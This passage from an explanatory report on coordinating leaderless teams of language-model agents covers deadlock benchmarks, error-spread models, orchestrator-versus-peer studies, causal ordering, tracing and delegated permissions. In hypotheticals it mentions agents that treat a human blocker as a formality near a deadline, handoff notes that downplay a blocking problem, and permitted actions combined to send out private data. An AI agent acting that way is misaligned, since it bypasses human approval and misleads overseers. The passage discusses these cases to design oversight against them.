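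Under the ICAO procedure cited in *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, a resolution advisory now always takes precedence over a conflicting instruction from a controller, mainly because the advisory is based on more accurate and more current information. In November 2002, EUROCONTROL's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002) called on pilots to follow a resolution advisory and inform the controller as soon as possible. Under US rules, once a crew reports that it is responding to an advisory, the controller must not issue an instruction that contradicts it.

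Engineers also changed the equipment. At Überlingen, both aircraft were descending close together while one crew followed its advisory and the other did not. Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes a 2004 proposal to correct how TCAS reversed its advisories when one aircraft did not comply. The resulting version, 7.1, detects such a vertical chase and can reverse the advisories. Its standard was approved in June 2008, almost six years after the collision.

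The rule does not give machines a general licence to overrule people. It makes sense for TCAS because TCAS has one narrow task, and its developers ran millions of simulations before airlines relied on it. Even so, a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground overrides it. A team of language-model agents has no comparable record, so the engineer's prohibition on restarting the database should prevail over any plan the agents make. The team still needs to settle beforehand which instructions take precedence, and to make sure that everyone who can give an instruction knows the order.

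### Deadlock and endless yielding

Unlike TCAS units, which follow rules that engineers wrote, language models that have to act at the same moment often have no such rule. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests what happens then, using the dining philosophers, a standard problem in computer science. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both adjacent forks to eat, and puts them down afterwards. If every agent picks up the fork on its right, the agents are deadlocked, because each is waiting for a fork that its neighbour will not release.

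At each step, an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds or wait. It sees its own state and its two forks but not the rest of the table. A game lasts at most 30 steps. The table gives the share of games that ended in deadlock, from 20 or 30 games per setting:

| Model | Acting at once | Acting at once, one message per step | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 65% | 0% |
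| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 60% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 87% | 0% |

A program that chose its moves at random reached deadlock in 13% of the simultaneous games, a lower rate than any of the models. The models did worse because they reasoned alike. In one game with three copies of GPT-5.2, each agent decided that a consistent order would help and took its right fork first. The plan was sensible, but it worked only if at least one agent took its left fork first.

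Taking turns removed the problem for three of the models, because each agent could see what the last one had done. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of those games, but in a different way. About 36% of its actions were to wait, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the games that ran out of time, the agents alternated between waiting and fruitless attempts to take forks, and no agent ever held two.

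Too much caution can therefore stop a team as well as too much haste. Agents can deadlock, with each holding something it won't release, or they can yield endlessly, like the two agents at the fragile bridge that each waited for the other to cross. Endless yielding may be harder for an observer to recognise, because each agent is deferring to the others and may still be sending polite messages.

Agents can escape from either state by choosing at random. Suppose two agents want the same task and each tosses a coin to decide whether to claim it or hold back. Exactly one of them claims it in half of all rounds, so the chance that they are still stuck after three rounds is one in eight. At three seconds per round, three rounds take nine of the ten seconds in the payment example. A fixed rule, such as letting the agent with the lower number go first, decides who takes the task without any coin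 tosses.

### Does more communication help?

Letting agents send one message per step did not reliably help in Hasan and BusiReddyGari's games. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 13 of 20 games with messages and 5 of 20 without, while messages made little difference for most of the other models. The messages arrived one step late, after the sender had already moved. Agents also often failed to do what they had announced. In GPT-5.2's simultaneous games with five agents, only 29% of stated intentions matched the action that followed.

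Several rounds of discussion before anyone moved were much more effective. The researchers tested this, along with several changes to the instructions, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks:

| What the agents had | Deadlock | Meals per step | Fairness (1 = equal shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 90% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
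| Three rounds before acting | 0% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Five rounds before acting | 5% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Advice to wait now and then | 0% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| A fixed order based on each agent's number | 0% | 0.73 | 0.41 |

Under the fixed order, even-numbered agents took the right fork first and odd-numbered agents took the left. The agents exchanged no messages and ate more than in any other setting. Three rounds of discussion also prevented deadlock, but needed four to five times as many calls to the model. Adding two more rounds did not improve the results. Giving the agents a record of the last three or five steps did not help either, and the deadlock rate stayed at 85% to 90%. The agents had all behaved identically, so the record gave them no agreed way to act differently.

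The benchmark counts meals per step, not per second, so the time agents spend talking doesn't affect the score. At three seconds per reply, three rounds of discussion and a choice of action would take twelve seconds, which is too long for the payment example. The fixed order would take only three seconds. More communication helps only when it comes before the commitment, changes what an agent does and fits within the deadline. A rule agreed beforehand can produce the same result without any discussion at the time.

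These results come from a simplified game. Each setting was run 20 times, so a setting with no deadlocks could still have a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. The researchers tested the remedies on only one of the models, which is no longer current. Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate also fell from 90% to 10% without any remedy when the group had ten agents instead of five, because it became less likely that every agent would end up holding exactly one fork. A real team of ten agents that all needed one shared database would not benefit in this way.

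In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Hasan and BusiReddyGari concluded that language models struggle to act simultaneously. The revised version attributes most of the difficulty to the rules the models work under. This interpretation fits the evidence better, since one extra paragraph of instructions took the worst model from 90% to zero. But it does not explain everything, because Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got very different results in the turn-taking game under the same rules.

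### Deciding before the deadline

Both the aircraft and the philosophers did best when someone had made most of the decision in advance. There are several ways to do this, and each has a drawback.

**Defaults when no reply comes.** Designers can specify what an agent does if it has heard nothing by a certain time. For a reversible action, they can compare the costs. Suppose that leaving the payments where they are would cost the shop $500 if the processor's warning is true, and that redirecting them would cost $2,000 if it is false. If *p* is the probability that the warning is true, redirecting is the better default only when

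*p* × 500 > (1 − *p*) × 2,000,

or when *p* is above 80%. The designers have to do this calculation beforehand, because an agent with ten seconds left should not be estimating probabilities. A default ignores whatever the missing reply would have said, so it will sometimes be wrong.

The defaults of different agents also have to be compatible. If the repair agent redirects payments to the second processor when it receives no message, but that processor's agent keeps its system closed when it receives none, a loss of contact will send payments to a closed system. Each default seems sensible on its own, so designers have to test them together.

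A fixed tie-breaking rule based on a number is fast because both agents can apply it without knowing each other's reasons. But they give up the chance to choose the better candidate, since an aircraft's address, for example, does not show which aircraft can climb more easily. The rule can also be unfair, as the philosophers' fixed order was, because the same agent may have to yield every time. Rotating the priority would spread the burden, but the agents would need to agree on whose turn it is, and a lost message could leave them with different answers.

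**A small vocabulary.** TCAS has little more than a dozen spoken advisories, and even those caused mistakes. In earlier versions, "adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant climb or descend less steeply, yet some pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced it with "level off, level off", which is harder to misunderstand but often requires a stronger manoeuvre than necessary. Agents face the same choice. "Redirect all payments" leaves less room for error than an instruction to redirect only those likely to fail, but it also moves payments that would have gone through.

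**Contingency plans.** While there is still time, agents can tell each other what they will do if something happens. The repair agent might announce at 14:00 that it will redirect payments if the first processor stops responding for five seconds. The customer agent can then prepare a notice and publish it when that happens, without waiting for a message. The sensitivities in Chopra and colleagues' protocol could serve this purpose if agents shared them early, although the protocol takes several rounds to pass them along.

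Three independent yes-or-no conditions produce eight possible situations, and ten produce 1,024, so a team can prepare only for those that are likely or especially harmful. A plan can also go out of date. If the second processor closes for maintenance at 14:30, the repair agent's announcement from 14:00 becomes dangerous, and everyone who relied on it needs to know. A contingency plan therefore lets agents communicate earlier, when they have more time, but doesn't remove the need to communicate.

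Trauma teams don't complete the cycle of read-back and confirmation for most messages. Agents under a deadline can likewise save confirmation for irreversible actions, and keep it short if a full read-back would take too long. Software can check the intended tool call in milliseconds, but this won't show whether the agent has misunderstood the purpose of the action.

For these actions, agents have to treat silence as a refusal. If the repair agent could restart the database unless somebody objected within three seconds, it could not tell a lost objection from consent. Under this rule, the agents will sometimes miss a deadline they could have met, because the engineer was slow to answer or her reply was lost. Designers have to accept that loss when they set the rule, because agents are most likely to treat a blocker as a formality near a deadline. If missing the deadline would be intolerable,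 designers need to arrange for a second person who can answer, or for a reversible action that allows more time, such as holding new payments in a queue.

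## How errors spread, and whether a leader helps

Rules agreed in advance can keep agents from interfering with each other, but they don't stop one agent's mistake from ending up in the finished work. An orchestrator that reads every result has a chance to catch such mistakes, but in a leaderless team the members have to catch them themselves.

### The simplest model

Suppose a task has *n* parts, agents get each part wrong with probability *p*, the mistakes are independent, and a single uncaught mistake spoils the result. Every part is right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the team fails with probability

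1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With five parts and a 10% chance of error in each, the team fails 41% of the time. Now let a peer check each part. The peer notices a mistake with probability *d*, and the author then corrects it. A mistake survives with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and the team fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

If peers notice 70% of mistakes, the error rate per part falls to 3% and the team fails 14% of the time.

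The formula doesn't include the checker's rank, so an orchestrator that notices 70% of mistakes gives the same 14% failure rate as peers that notice 70%. A leader helps only if it notices more mistakes or makes sure that the checks happen. Making sure they happen can help a lot. If peers check each part only half the time, because each assumes that another has done it, the team fails 29% of the time instead of 14%.

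*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) uses the same model to define error amplification as the team's failure probability divided by *p*. This gives 4.1 without checks and 1.4 with them. The factor cannot exceed *n*, because the chance of at least one of *n* mistakes is at most the sum of their chances, *np*. The factor compares a team doing five parts with an agent doing one. A single agent doing all five parts with the same error rate would also fail 41% of the time, so dividing the work doesn't create this risk.

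Correlated errors can lower or raise the failure rate. If mistakes tend to fall in the same tasks, fewer tasks fail. In the extreme case, where either all five parts are wrong or none is, an unchecked team fails only 10% of the time. But a checker that shares half of the author's mistakes, as a copy of the same model might, catches only 35% of them instead of 70%, and the failure rate with checking rises from 14% to 29%.

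Checkers also object to correct work. If a peer wrongly objects to 10% of correct parts, a five-part task has on average 0.45 false alarms and 0.35 caught mistakes. False alarms take time to deal with, and they add errors if the author gives in and breaks something that worked. If half of them have this effect, the error rate per part is 3% + 90% × 10% × 50% = 7.5%, and the team fails 32% of the time. If peers wrongly objected to about 16% of correct parts, the team would do just as well without checking.

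### How an error passes from agent to agent

The model leaves out copying, in which an agent reads a false statement and builds on it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes this with an equation borrowed from the study of epidemics. In its early stage, the spread follows

*s*(*t* + 1) ≈ ((1 − *δ*)*I* + *βA*) *s*(*t*).

Here *s* lists how likely each agent is to hold the error, *A* records who reads whom, *β* is the rate at which an error passes along a link, and *δ* is the rate at which an agent drops it. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *s* unchanged. The error grows if *βρ*(*A*) > *δ*. The term *ρ*(*A*) is the largest eigenvalue of *A* and measures how densely the agents are connected. In a team of five, *ρ*(*A*) is 4 if all the agents read one another, and 2 if four of them communicate only with the fifth, the hub. With *β* at 0.1 and *δ* at 0.3, an error would spread in the first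 team and die out in the second.

This calculation favours the hub, but in the experiments in *From Spark to Fire*, errors quickly reached nearly everyone in teams with a hub or very dense connections, and built up more slowly when communication was decentralised. This is probably because a leader also relays messages. If an orchestrator accepts the false claim that the engineer has confirmed the backup, every agent hears it from the source it has most reason to trust.

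### A comparison with equal compute

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest comparison of single agents, led teams and leaderless teams. The revised version covers 260 configurations, which combine six benchmarks, five arrangements and up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Besides the single agent, the arrangements were:

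- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three agents and cross-checks their work over as many as five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate one another's answers for three rounds and settle on one.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the work, and the agents can also exchange some messages directly.

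Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts and used about 4,800 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per trial. The decentralised teams took 26 turns on average and the single agent took 7, so the teams had far fewer tokens for each turn. The experiment therefore tests whether dividing a fixed number of tokens among several agents improves results. A team might do better if it could use more tokens than the single agent.

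The table gives each team's success rate relative to the single agent's. On Finance-Agent, for example, +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
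| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The kind of task mattered much more than whether the team had a leader. A question about a company can be split into separate parts, so one agent could read the regulatory news, another could read the official filings and a third could study the effects on operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team with a leader assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and only the third agent did necessary work.

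The decentralised teams did better than the centralised ones on three of these benchmarks and worse on two. Most of the gaps were small, and the SWE-bench figures come from only 20 tasks per configuration. On Terminal-Bench, the sixth benchmark, the centralised teams did 19.2% worse than one agent. These results give little reason to expect a leader to raise the success rate, but they show that agents that exchange no information usually do badly.

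### What the factor of 17.2 counts

Kim and colleagues also report error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised, with the single agent at 1. These factors cannot be ratios of failure rates, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, and a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

The revised paper separates two measures. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3, but calculating it from their average success rates gives 1.18 for independent teams and values within 3% of 1 for the others. The trace-level factors, which range from 4.4 to 17.2, estimate the extra work that results from coordination failures, based on the tokens in recorded runs. The description includes no formula for turning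 tokens into a factor, so outsiders can't easily check these figures.

The error factor is also hard to reconcile with the other results. Independent teams have the highest factor, 17.2, even though their agents never communicate and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for them. Elsewhere, the researchers attribute this factor to individual mistakes that reach the final output unchecked. But when they counted factual errors, independent teams made only 4.6% more than a single agent, while teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer on average.

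Banu rightly warns against using 17.2 and 4.4 as values of the simple model. The factors support ranking teams that check their work above teams that don't, but a designer can't use them to estimate how many more mistakes to expect.

The breakdown by kind of error is more informative:

| Error | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
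| Numbers more than 5% off | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out established information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Failed coordination | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Peer agents achieved most of the error reduction that an orchestrator did. They did as well as the orchestrator on numerical errors, since any agent can recalculate a number, and somewhat worse on omissions, which are easier to notice when all the material is in one context window.

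### How far the results generalise

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to predict success rates from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, it accounted for about 37% of the variation (R² = 0.373). The earlier abstract of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, based on 180 configurations and four benchmarks, reported an R² of 0.513.

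The coordination measures add little even to that modest fit, since an equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached a fit of 0.360. Error amplification had no detectable effect by itself once the other measures were included. The researchers assigned each arrangement one amplification factor for all benchmarks, so the equation can hardly separate the effect of amplification from that of other differences between arrangements.

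The equation was better at choosing an arrangement than at predicting a score, and picked the best one for 87% of the configurations left out. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's summary of the earlier version, describes this as success on "unseen tasks", but in the revised paper those configurations come from the same six benchmarks as the rest. When the researchers tried the equation on three newer models, it recommended the hybrid arrangement each time, but the hybrid was never the best.

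A team adds little when a single agent is already strong, and this is the result that held up best under stricter statistical tests. Kim and colleagues place the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. That threshold doesn't always hold, since two agents in DeLM improved on single agents that already solved more than 70% of their tasks.

### When agents choose their own roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reached a conclusion much less favourable to leaders. The experiment comprised about 25,000 task runs with eight models, teams of 4 to 256 agents and eight protocols. The paper gives detailed results for four of the protocols. In a pilot, eight copies of GPT-4.1-mini used each of them on the same difficult tasks:

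| Protocol | How the agents settle their roles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | They act in a fixed order, and each reads all the finished work before choosing a role or sitting out | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns every role, and the others then work in parallel | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | All announce their intentions at once, then all decide | 0.510 |
| Shared | All decide at once, with a record of roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

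The fixed order scored 44% higher than the shared protocol, which gave the agents the most autonomy. In a later test with 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed order scored 0.875, 14% higher than the coordinator's 0.767. Two other models showed gains of about 12%.

The fixed-order team is leaderless because no agent assigns the work. Its designer sets the order, and each agent fills a gap it can see. In the other two leaderless protocols, several agents could choose the same role because none had seen the others' current work. The coordinator scored at least 25% higher than either of those two protocols, so the experiment doesn't show that removing a leader helps in general.

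A language model gave each answer one to four points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The score is the total divided by 16, so the difference between 0.875 and 0.767 is less than two points. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may prefer longer answers and that the tasks were synthetic. The smallest teams had four agents, so the results don't show whether one agent would have done as well.

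Letting agents choose their own roles also helped some models and hurt others. In a separate comparison, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% over fixed roles but lowered that of GLM-5, an open model, by 9.6%. GLM-5 still did better in a fixed order than under a coordinator, so it may have needed a clear procedure more than a leader. However, the fixed order is slow because 16 agents have to work one after another.

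### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies use the same words for different arrangements. The orchestrator in Kim and colleagues' experiment receives the results and can send work back for several rounds, while Dochkina's coordinator makes one plan before the work starts and never checks the results. Dochkina's coordinator lost to a team whose members read one another's finished work, which shows a weakness of planning without review but is little evidence about a leader that checks.

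"Decentralised" is just as ambiguous. In Kim and colleagues' decentralised teams, three agents read one another's answers and discuss them. Dochkina's most autonomous agents choose at the same time without seeing any current work, which makes them more like Kim and colleagues' independent teams. Those independent teams and Dochkina's most autonomous agents each came last in most of their respective comparisons.

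The tasks and measures differ too. Kim and colleagues mostly counted solved tasks under an equal token budget, whereas Dochkina scored written solutions to business problems. The two protocols in the main comparison needed almost the same number of model calls, but later agents in the fixed order had more to read. Another agent can easily improve a written plan after reading it, but not undo an early mistake in a chain of dependent steps.

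The two findings are compatible. Both suggest that agents do better when they see one another's actual results before committing to their own. Neither study directly compares the fixed order with a checking orchestrator on the same tasks and with the same budget.

### What failure counts add

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts failures into 14 types, in a scheme called MAST. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) counts the labels in the released MAST data, which cover 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Specification failures appeared in 58.1% of the traces, misalignment between agents in 53.3% and verification failures in 55.2%. Many traces had more than one kind, and about a quarter had none. No single remedy would have been enough, because clearer specifications, better messages and checks on the result each address a different kind of failure.

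He also used the traces to test the simple model, in which each handoff independently goes wrong with probability *q*, so a run with *h* handoffs contains at least one misalignment with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ʰ. After allowing for differences between frameworks, He estimated *q* at about 6%, or one handoff in sixteen. The evidence that failures rise with the number of handoffs comes mainly from one framework, Magentic. Runs that go wrong also tend to loop and accumulate handoffs, so the estimate is probably too high.

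*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) starts from 22,848 closed issues that developers raised in 21 popular projects. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern several agents, and manual review reduced these to 944. Orchestration and execution was the largest category, at 22.0% of the 944. It includes 62 coordination and handoff issues (about 6.6% of the 944) and 40 errors in the order of execution. In one handoff issue, an agent could not correctly transfer control back to the agent above it. Another 14.7% of the issues concerned memory and state, including 36 in which agents saw different versions of the same information.

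These counts show that handoffs cause trouble in ordinary use, and which failures developers notice. They can't show how often handoffs fail, because nobody knows how many succeeded. They also overrepresent visible faults. Developers report a program that crashes during a transfer, but they may not report a handoff note that describes a blocking problem as a minor caveat, because the software appears to work. The counts also don't separate teams with a leader from teams without one, so they can't show which fail more often.

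The way the issues were selected adds uncertainty. Rehman and colleagues recorded only the first problem in each issue, and two of the projects supplied 28% of the final set. In a random trial sample of 500 issues, people judged 102 relevant. At that rate, the full collection would contain about 4,700 relevant issues, but the final set has only 944. The final filter may have missed many, or the criteria may have become stricter. The categories are useful as a list of things to test, but the percentages could change considerably with another filter.

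### When peers can replace a leader's checks

Peers need to see finished work together with the original task. They can find a mistake in the repair agent's test of the new connection limit if they see the exact command and the results, but not if they see only an announcement that the test is about to start.

Every part of the work also needs a named checker. An orchestrator can fill this role by reading what the agents return, but a fixed rule can instead assign agents to check each other. In the payment incident, the diagnosis agent could check the repair agent's work, the repair agent could check the customer agent's, and the customer agent could check the diagnosis agent's. The work then counts as finished only when every check is on record, and an objection with evidence stops the work until someone has dealt with the objection.

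Even when each part passes its own check, the parts may not fit together. The repair may be correct and the customer notice well written, but the notice may promise a time that the repair can't meet. So some agent has to compare the assembled result with the original request. That agent needs no authority over the others, and agents can take turns in the role. This comparison matters most for omissions, where Kim and colleagues found a clear advantage for the orchestrator.

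The checker also has to make different mistakes from the author. Where there is no outside source to check against, using a different model may help, but the evidence is thin. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed-model teams on BrowseComp-Plus. Mixed decentralised teams scored 2.0 percentage points higher on average than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower. A weaker model seems to cause fewer problems among peers than under an orchestrator, although most of the small gain probably came from the stronger model.

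### When one agent does better

Handoffs between agents introduce errors that the team then has to catch. If each part goes wrong 10% of the time and handing it over adds a 6% risk of error, the rate He estimated, the combined error rate is 1 − 0.90 × 0.94, or 15.4%. To match the 10% error rate of an agent working alone, the team's checkers have to catch about 35% of all errors. If they catch fewer, and the team gains nothing else from dividing the work, one agent is the safer choice.

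One agent is also better when each step depends on the last, as in PlanCraft. For example, three agents could not check the backup, then restart the database, then test a payment any faster than one agent could. But three agents can divide up the search for a cause in the processor's, database's and network's logs, with each agent searching one set of logs, and then compare what they find.

Closely connected work is also usually better done by one agent if the software can't give several agents access to the same files or records. CooperBench showed this with pairs of agents that could only exchange messages.

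Whether a leader helps also depends on the amount of material. He modelled a led team as a tree in which each layer summarises its findings for the layer above, and estimated that a team with one added layer delivers 53.6% of the findings a single agent would. At equal cost, the team catches up with the single agent at about 403 findings, where a finding is something like a fact retrieved or a file read. The true threshold may be lower, because much of the estimated loss comes from search results that an agent didn't mention in its next turn, and some of those were probably irrelevant. Peers that read a shared log avoid the extra layer of summary, but each still has to fit what it needs from the others into its own context window.

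## How people can see, stop and correct a leaderless team

Some errors will get past every check the agents make on one another, so people have to oversee the team. They need to know what it is doing, approve consequential actions, stop it when necessary and find out what went wrong. An orchestrator makes all four tasks easier because it gives people one record to read and one program to halt.

| Task | With an orchestrator | In a leaderless team |
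|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the team is doing | Read the orchestrator's plan and the results it has received | Combine several incomplete records |
| Approving actions | Review proposals where they all pass through | Catch a proposal from any agent that has the tool |
| Stopping | Halt the orchestrator, and nobody assigns new work | Halt every agent, because each can continue alone |
| Finding the cause of a failure | Start from the record of who received which task | Search for a cause that may lie between two agents' records |

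### Putting events in order

Suppose the agents in the payment incident exchange three messages:

1. The diagnosis agent tells the repair agent to raise the connection limit to 200.
2. The repair agent tells the customer agent that the new limit is in place.
3. The customer agent tells the diagnosis agent that it has announced the recovery to customers.

If each message has an identifier and also includes the identifier of the message that prompted it, the engineer can trace the announcement back to the original instruction. To place other events in the sequence, such as file reads and tool calls, she needs some measure of time. The agents' clocks may disagree. In this example, the repair agent's clock is two minutes slow:

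| Event | Agent's own clock | Lamport's counter |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis agent sends message 1 | 14:05 | 1 |
| Repair agent receives message 1 | 14:03 | 2 |
| Repair agent sends message 2 | 14:04 | 3 |
| Customer agent receives message 2 | 14:06 | 4 |
| Customer agent sends message 3 | 14:07 | 5 |
| Diagnosis agent receives message 3 | 14:07 | 6 |

When the log is sorted by clock time, the repair agent appears to announce the new limit a minute before anyone asked for it. The engineer could wrongly conclude that the agent acted without an instruction.

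*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) orders events by whether one could have influenced another. One event happened before another if the same agent did the first and then the second, if the first was sending a message and the second was receiving it, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Two events are concurrent if no chain connects them in either direction, which means that neither could have affected the other.

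Each agent keeps a counter, adds one for every event and attaches the current value to every message it sends. When an agent with counter *L* receives a message with the number *m*, it sets

*L* = max(*L*, *m*) + 1.

A cause then always has a lower number than its effect, but an event with a lower number did not necessarily influence one with a higher number. For example, if the diagnosis agent opens a log file right after sending message 1, that event gets the number 2. The repair agent's announcement has the number 3, although neither event influenced the other.

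A vector clock removes this ambiguity by keeping one counter for each agent. If the counters are listed in the order diagnosis, repair, customer, then opening the log file gets (2, 0, 0) and the repair agent's announcement gets (1, 2, 0). One event happened before another only if none of its numbers is higher and at least one is lower. Here, opening the log file has the higher first number and the announcement has the higher second number, so the two events are concurrent.

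Causal order shows which earlier events could have influenced an agent, but not which of them did. In a shared workspace, the software can establish that order only if it records who reads each entry as well as who writes it.

### A consistent picture of a moving team

The engineer may also want to know the state of the whole team at a given moment. Suppose a dashboard collects each agent's status in turn. The repair agent replies, then raises the limit and sends message 2. The customer agent replies after reading that message. The dashboard now shows the old limit and a customer agent that believes the limit has changed, so the agent's belief appears to have no basis.

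Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, showed how to avoid such contradictions without stopping the system. A snapshot is consistent if, for every message it shows as received, it also shows the sending. It may include messages that somebody has sent and nobody has yet received, but it has to list them as in transit. The procedure needs no controller:

1. The software running any agent can start. It records that agent's state and sends a marker to every other agent before sending anything else.
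2. When another agent's software receives its first marker, it records its own agent's state and sends markers to all the others in the same way.
3. It then keeps a copy of every message that arrives from each remaining agent until that agent's marker arrives. Those messages were in transit.
4. The snapshot is complete when every agent has received a marker from every other agent.

If the software records the repair agent's state before that agent sends message 2, the marker reaches the customer agent before message 2 does. The customer agent's state is therefore also recorded before message 2 arrives, and the contradiction cannot occur.

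The snapshot method relies on messages between any two agents arriving reliably and in order. The software records the agents at slightly different times, so the snapshot may show a state the team was never in, though it could have been. Snapshots are therefore useful for detecting conditions that last, such as a deadlock, but can easily miss a fault that lasts only a second. They can also show that the team has finished, which Chopra and colleagues warn that leaderless teams may fail to notice.

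The recorded state of an agent built on a language model should include its context window, the tasks it has claimed and any unfinished tool calls. The payment database sends no markers, so somebody has to read its settings separately.

### What tracing standards leave out

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It records each operation as a timed span, and spans that share an identifier form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent or a workflow, and executing a tool. It still has the status "Development", so it may change. The related *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* cover calls to models and the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools.

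OpenTelemetry's list of agent spans has no entry for a handoff or a human approval. Developers can add their own spans for these, but another company's software may not recognise them. A trace of the payment incident could therefore show that the repair agent ran and called the restart tool, but include no standard record of who handed it the task or whether the engineer confirmed the backup.

The structure of a trace also suits an orchestrator better than a group of peers. Each span has at most one parent, much as a helper has one orchestrator that called it. When the repair agent acts on messages from two peers, its action has two causes, and its span can't have both as parents. OpenTelemetry allows extra links between spans, but the developer has to program them.

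### Authority that travels with a task

A trace records what agents did, whereas permissions limit what they can do. A handoff should never widen those permissions. Let *P*₀ be what a person allows for a task and *G*ₖ what the sender chooses to pass on at handoff *k*. The permission attached to the task after that handoff is

*P*ₖ = *P*ₖ₋₁ ∩ *G*ₖ.

The set of permissions can stay the same or shrink with each handover. For example, an engineer might let the team read logs, change settings and make trial payments during an incident. The diagnosis agent hands over the repair with permission to change settings and make trial payments. The repair agent then asks the payment processor's agent for help and passes on only the permission to make trial payments. The processor's agent cannot restore the permission to change settings.

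The repair agent must have both a permission for the action and a role that allows it. The diagnosis agent has no tool for changing settings, but it can pass on the engineer's permission to an agent that has one. If the repair agent relied only on its own permissions, the customer agent could get it to make a change that the customer agent isn't allowed to make. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes this weakness, in which a program with broad authority misuses it on behalf of one with less.

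To enforce these limits, a service needs to know which agent is calling and how it got its permission. A delegation record can name the person who gave the permission, the agent that received it, the task, the permitted actions and the expiry time. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a credential that any holder can restrict without contacting a central server. Each new restriction *c*ₖ changes the signature *s* according to

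*s*ₖ = *H*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *c*ₖ),

where *H* is a function that nobody can practically reverse. A holder can calculate the next signature but not the previous one, so it can add restrictions but not remove them. The service that issued the credential has the original key, recalculates the chain and checks every restriction. Someone who steals a copy can still use it, unless one of the restrictions ties it to a particular agent.

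*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, can identify both the person and the agent acting for that person. It can also list earlier agents in the chain, but services must not base access decisions on them. A complete list of delegations therefore does not prove that each agent passed on only the access it was allowed to share.

### Checking approval where the action happens

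The restart tool itself checks that the engineer has confirmed, so the check applies however a restart is requested. Zhu and colleagues argue that adding permission checks to individual applications is not enough, because agents choose their steps as they go. In their system, the software that runs the agents requires explicit authorisation before high-risk actions, and agents can also ask the user for clarification.

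An approval should cover one exact tool call and expire soon. If the engineer confirms at 14:30 that last night's backup is in place, she has not approved a restart at 18:00, after thousands more payments. People should also review the calls that the tool refuses, because even when the final action is safe, a damaged handoff note can go unnoticed and keep misleading other agents.

Several permitted actions can add up to something nobody approved. For example, one agent may be allowed to copy customer records into the shared workspace, and another to email files from it to outside partners. Neither call looks suspicious alone, but together they send private data out of the company. An orchestrator might detect the combination, but it can't be detected by checking each call separately. If the records kept a privacy label when copied, and the mail tool had to read that label before sending,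 the tool would block the email whichever agent tried to send it.

### Human approval and its limits

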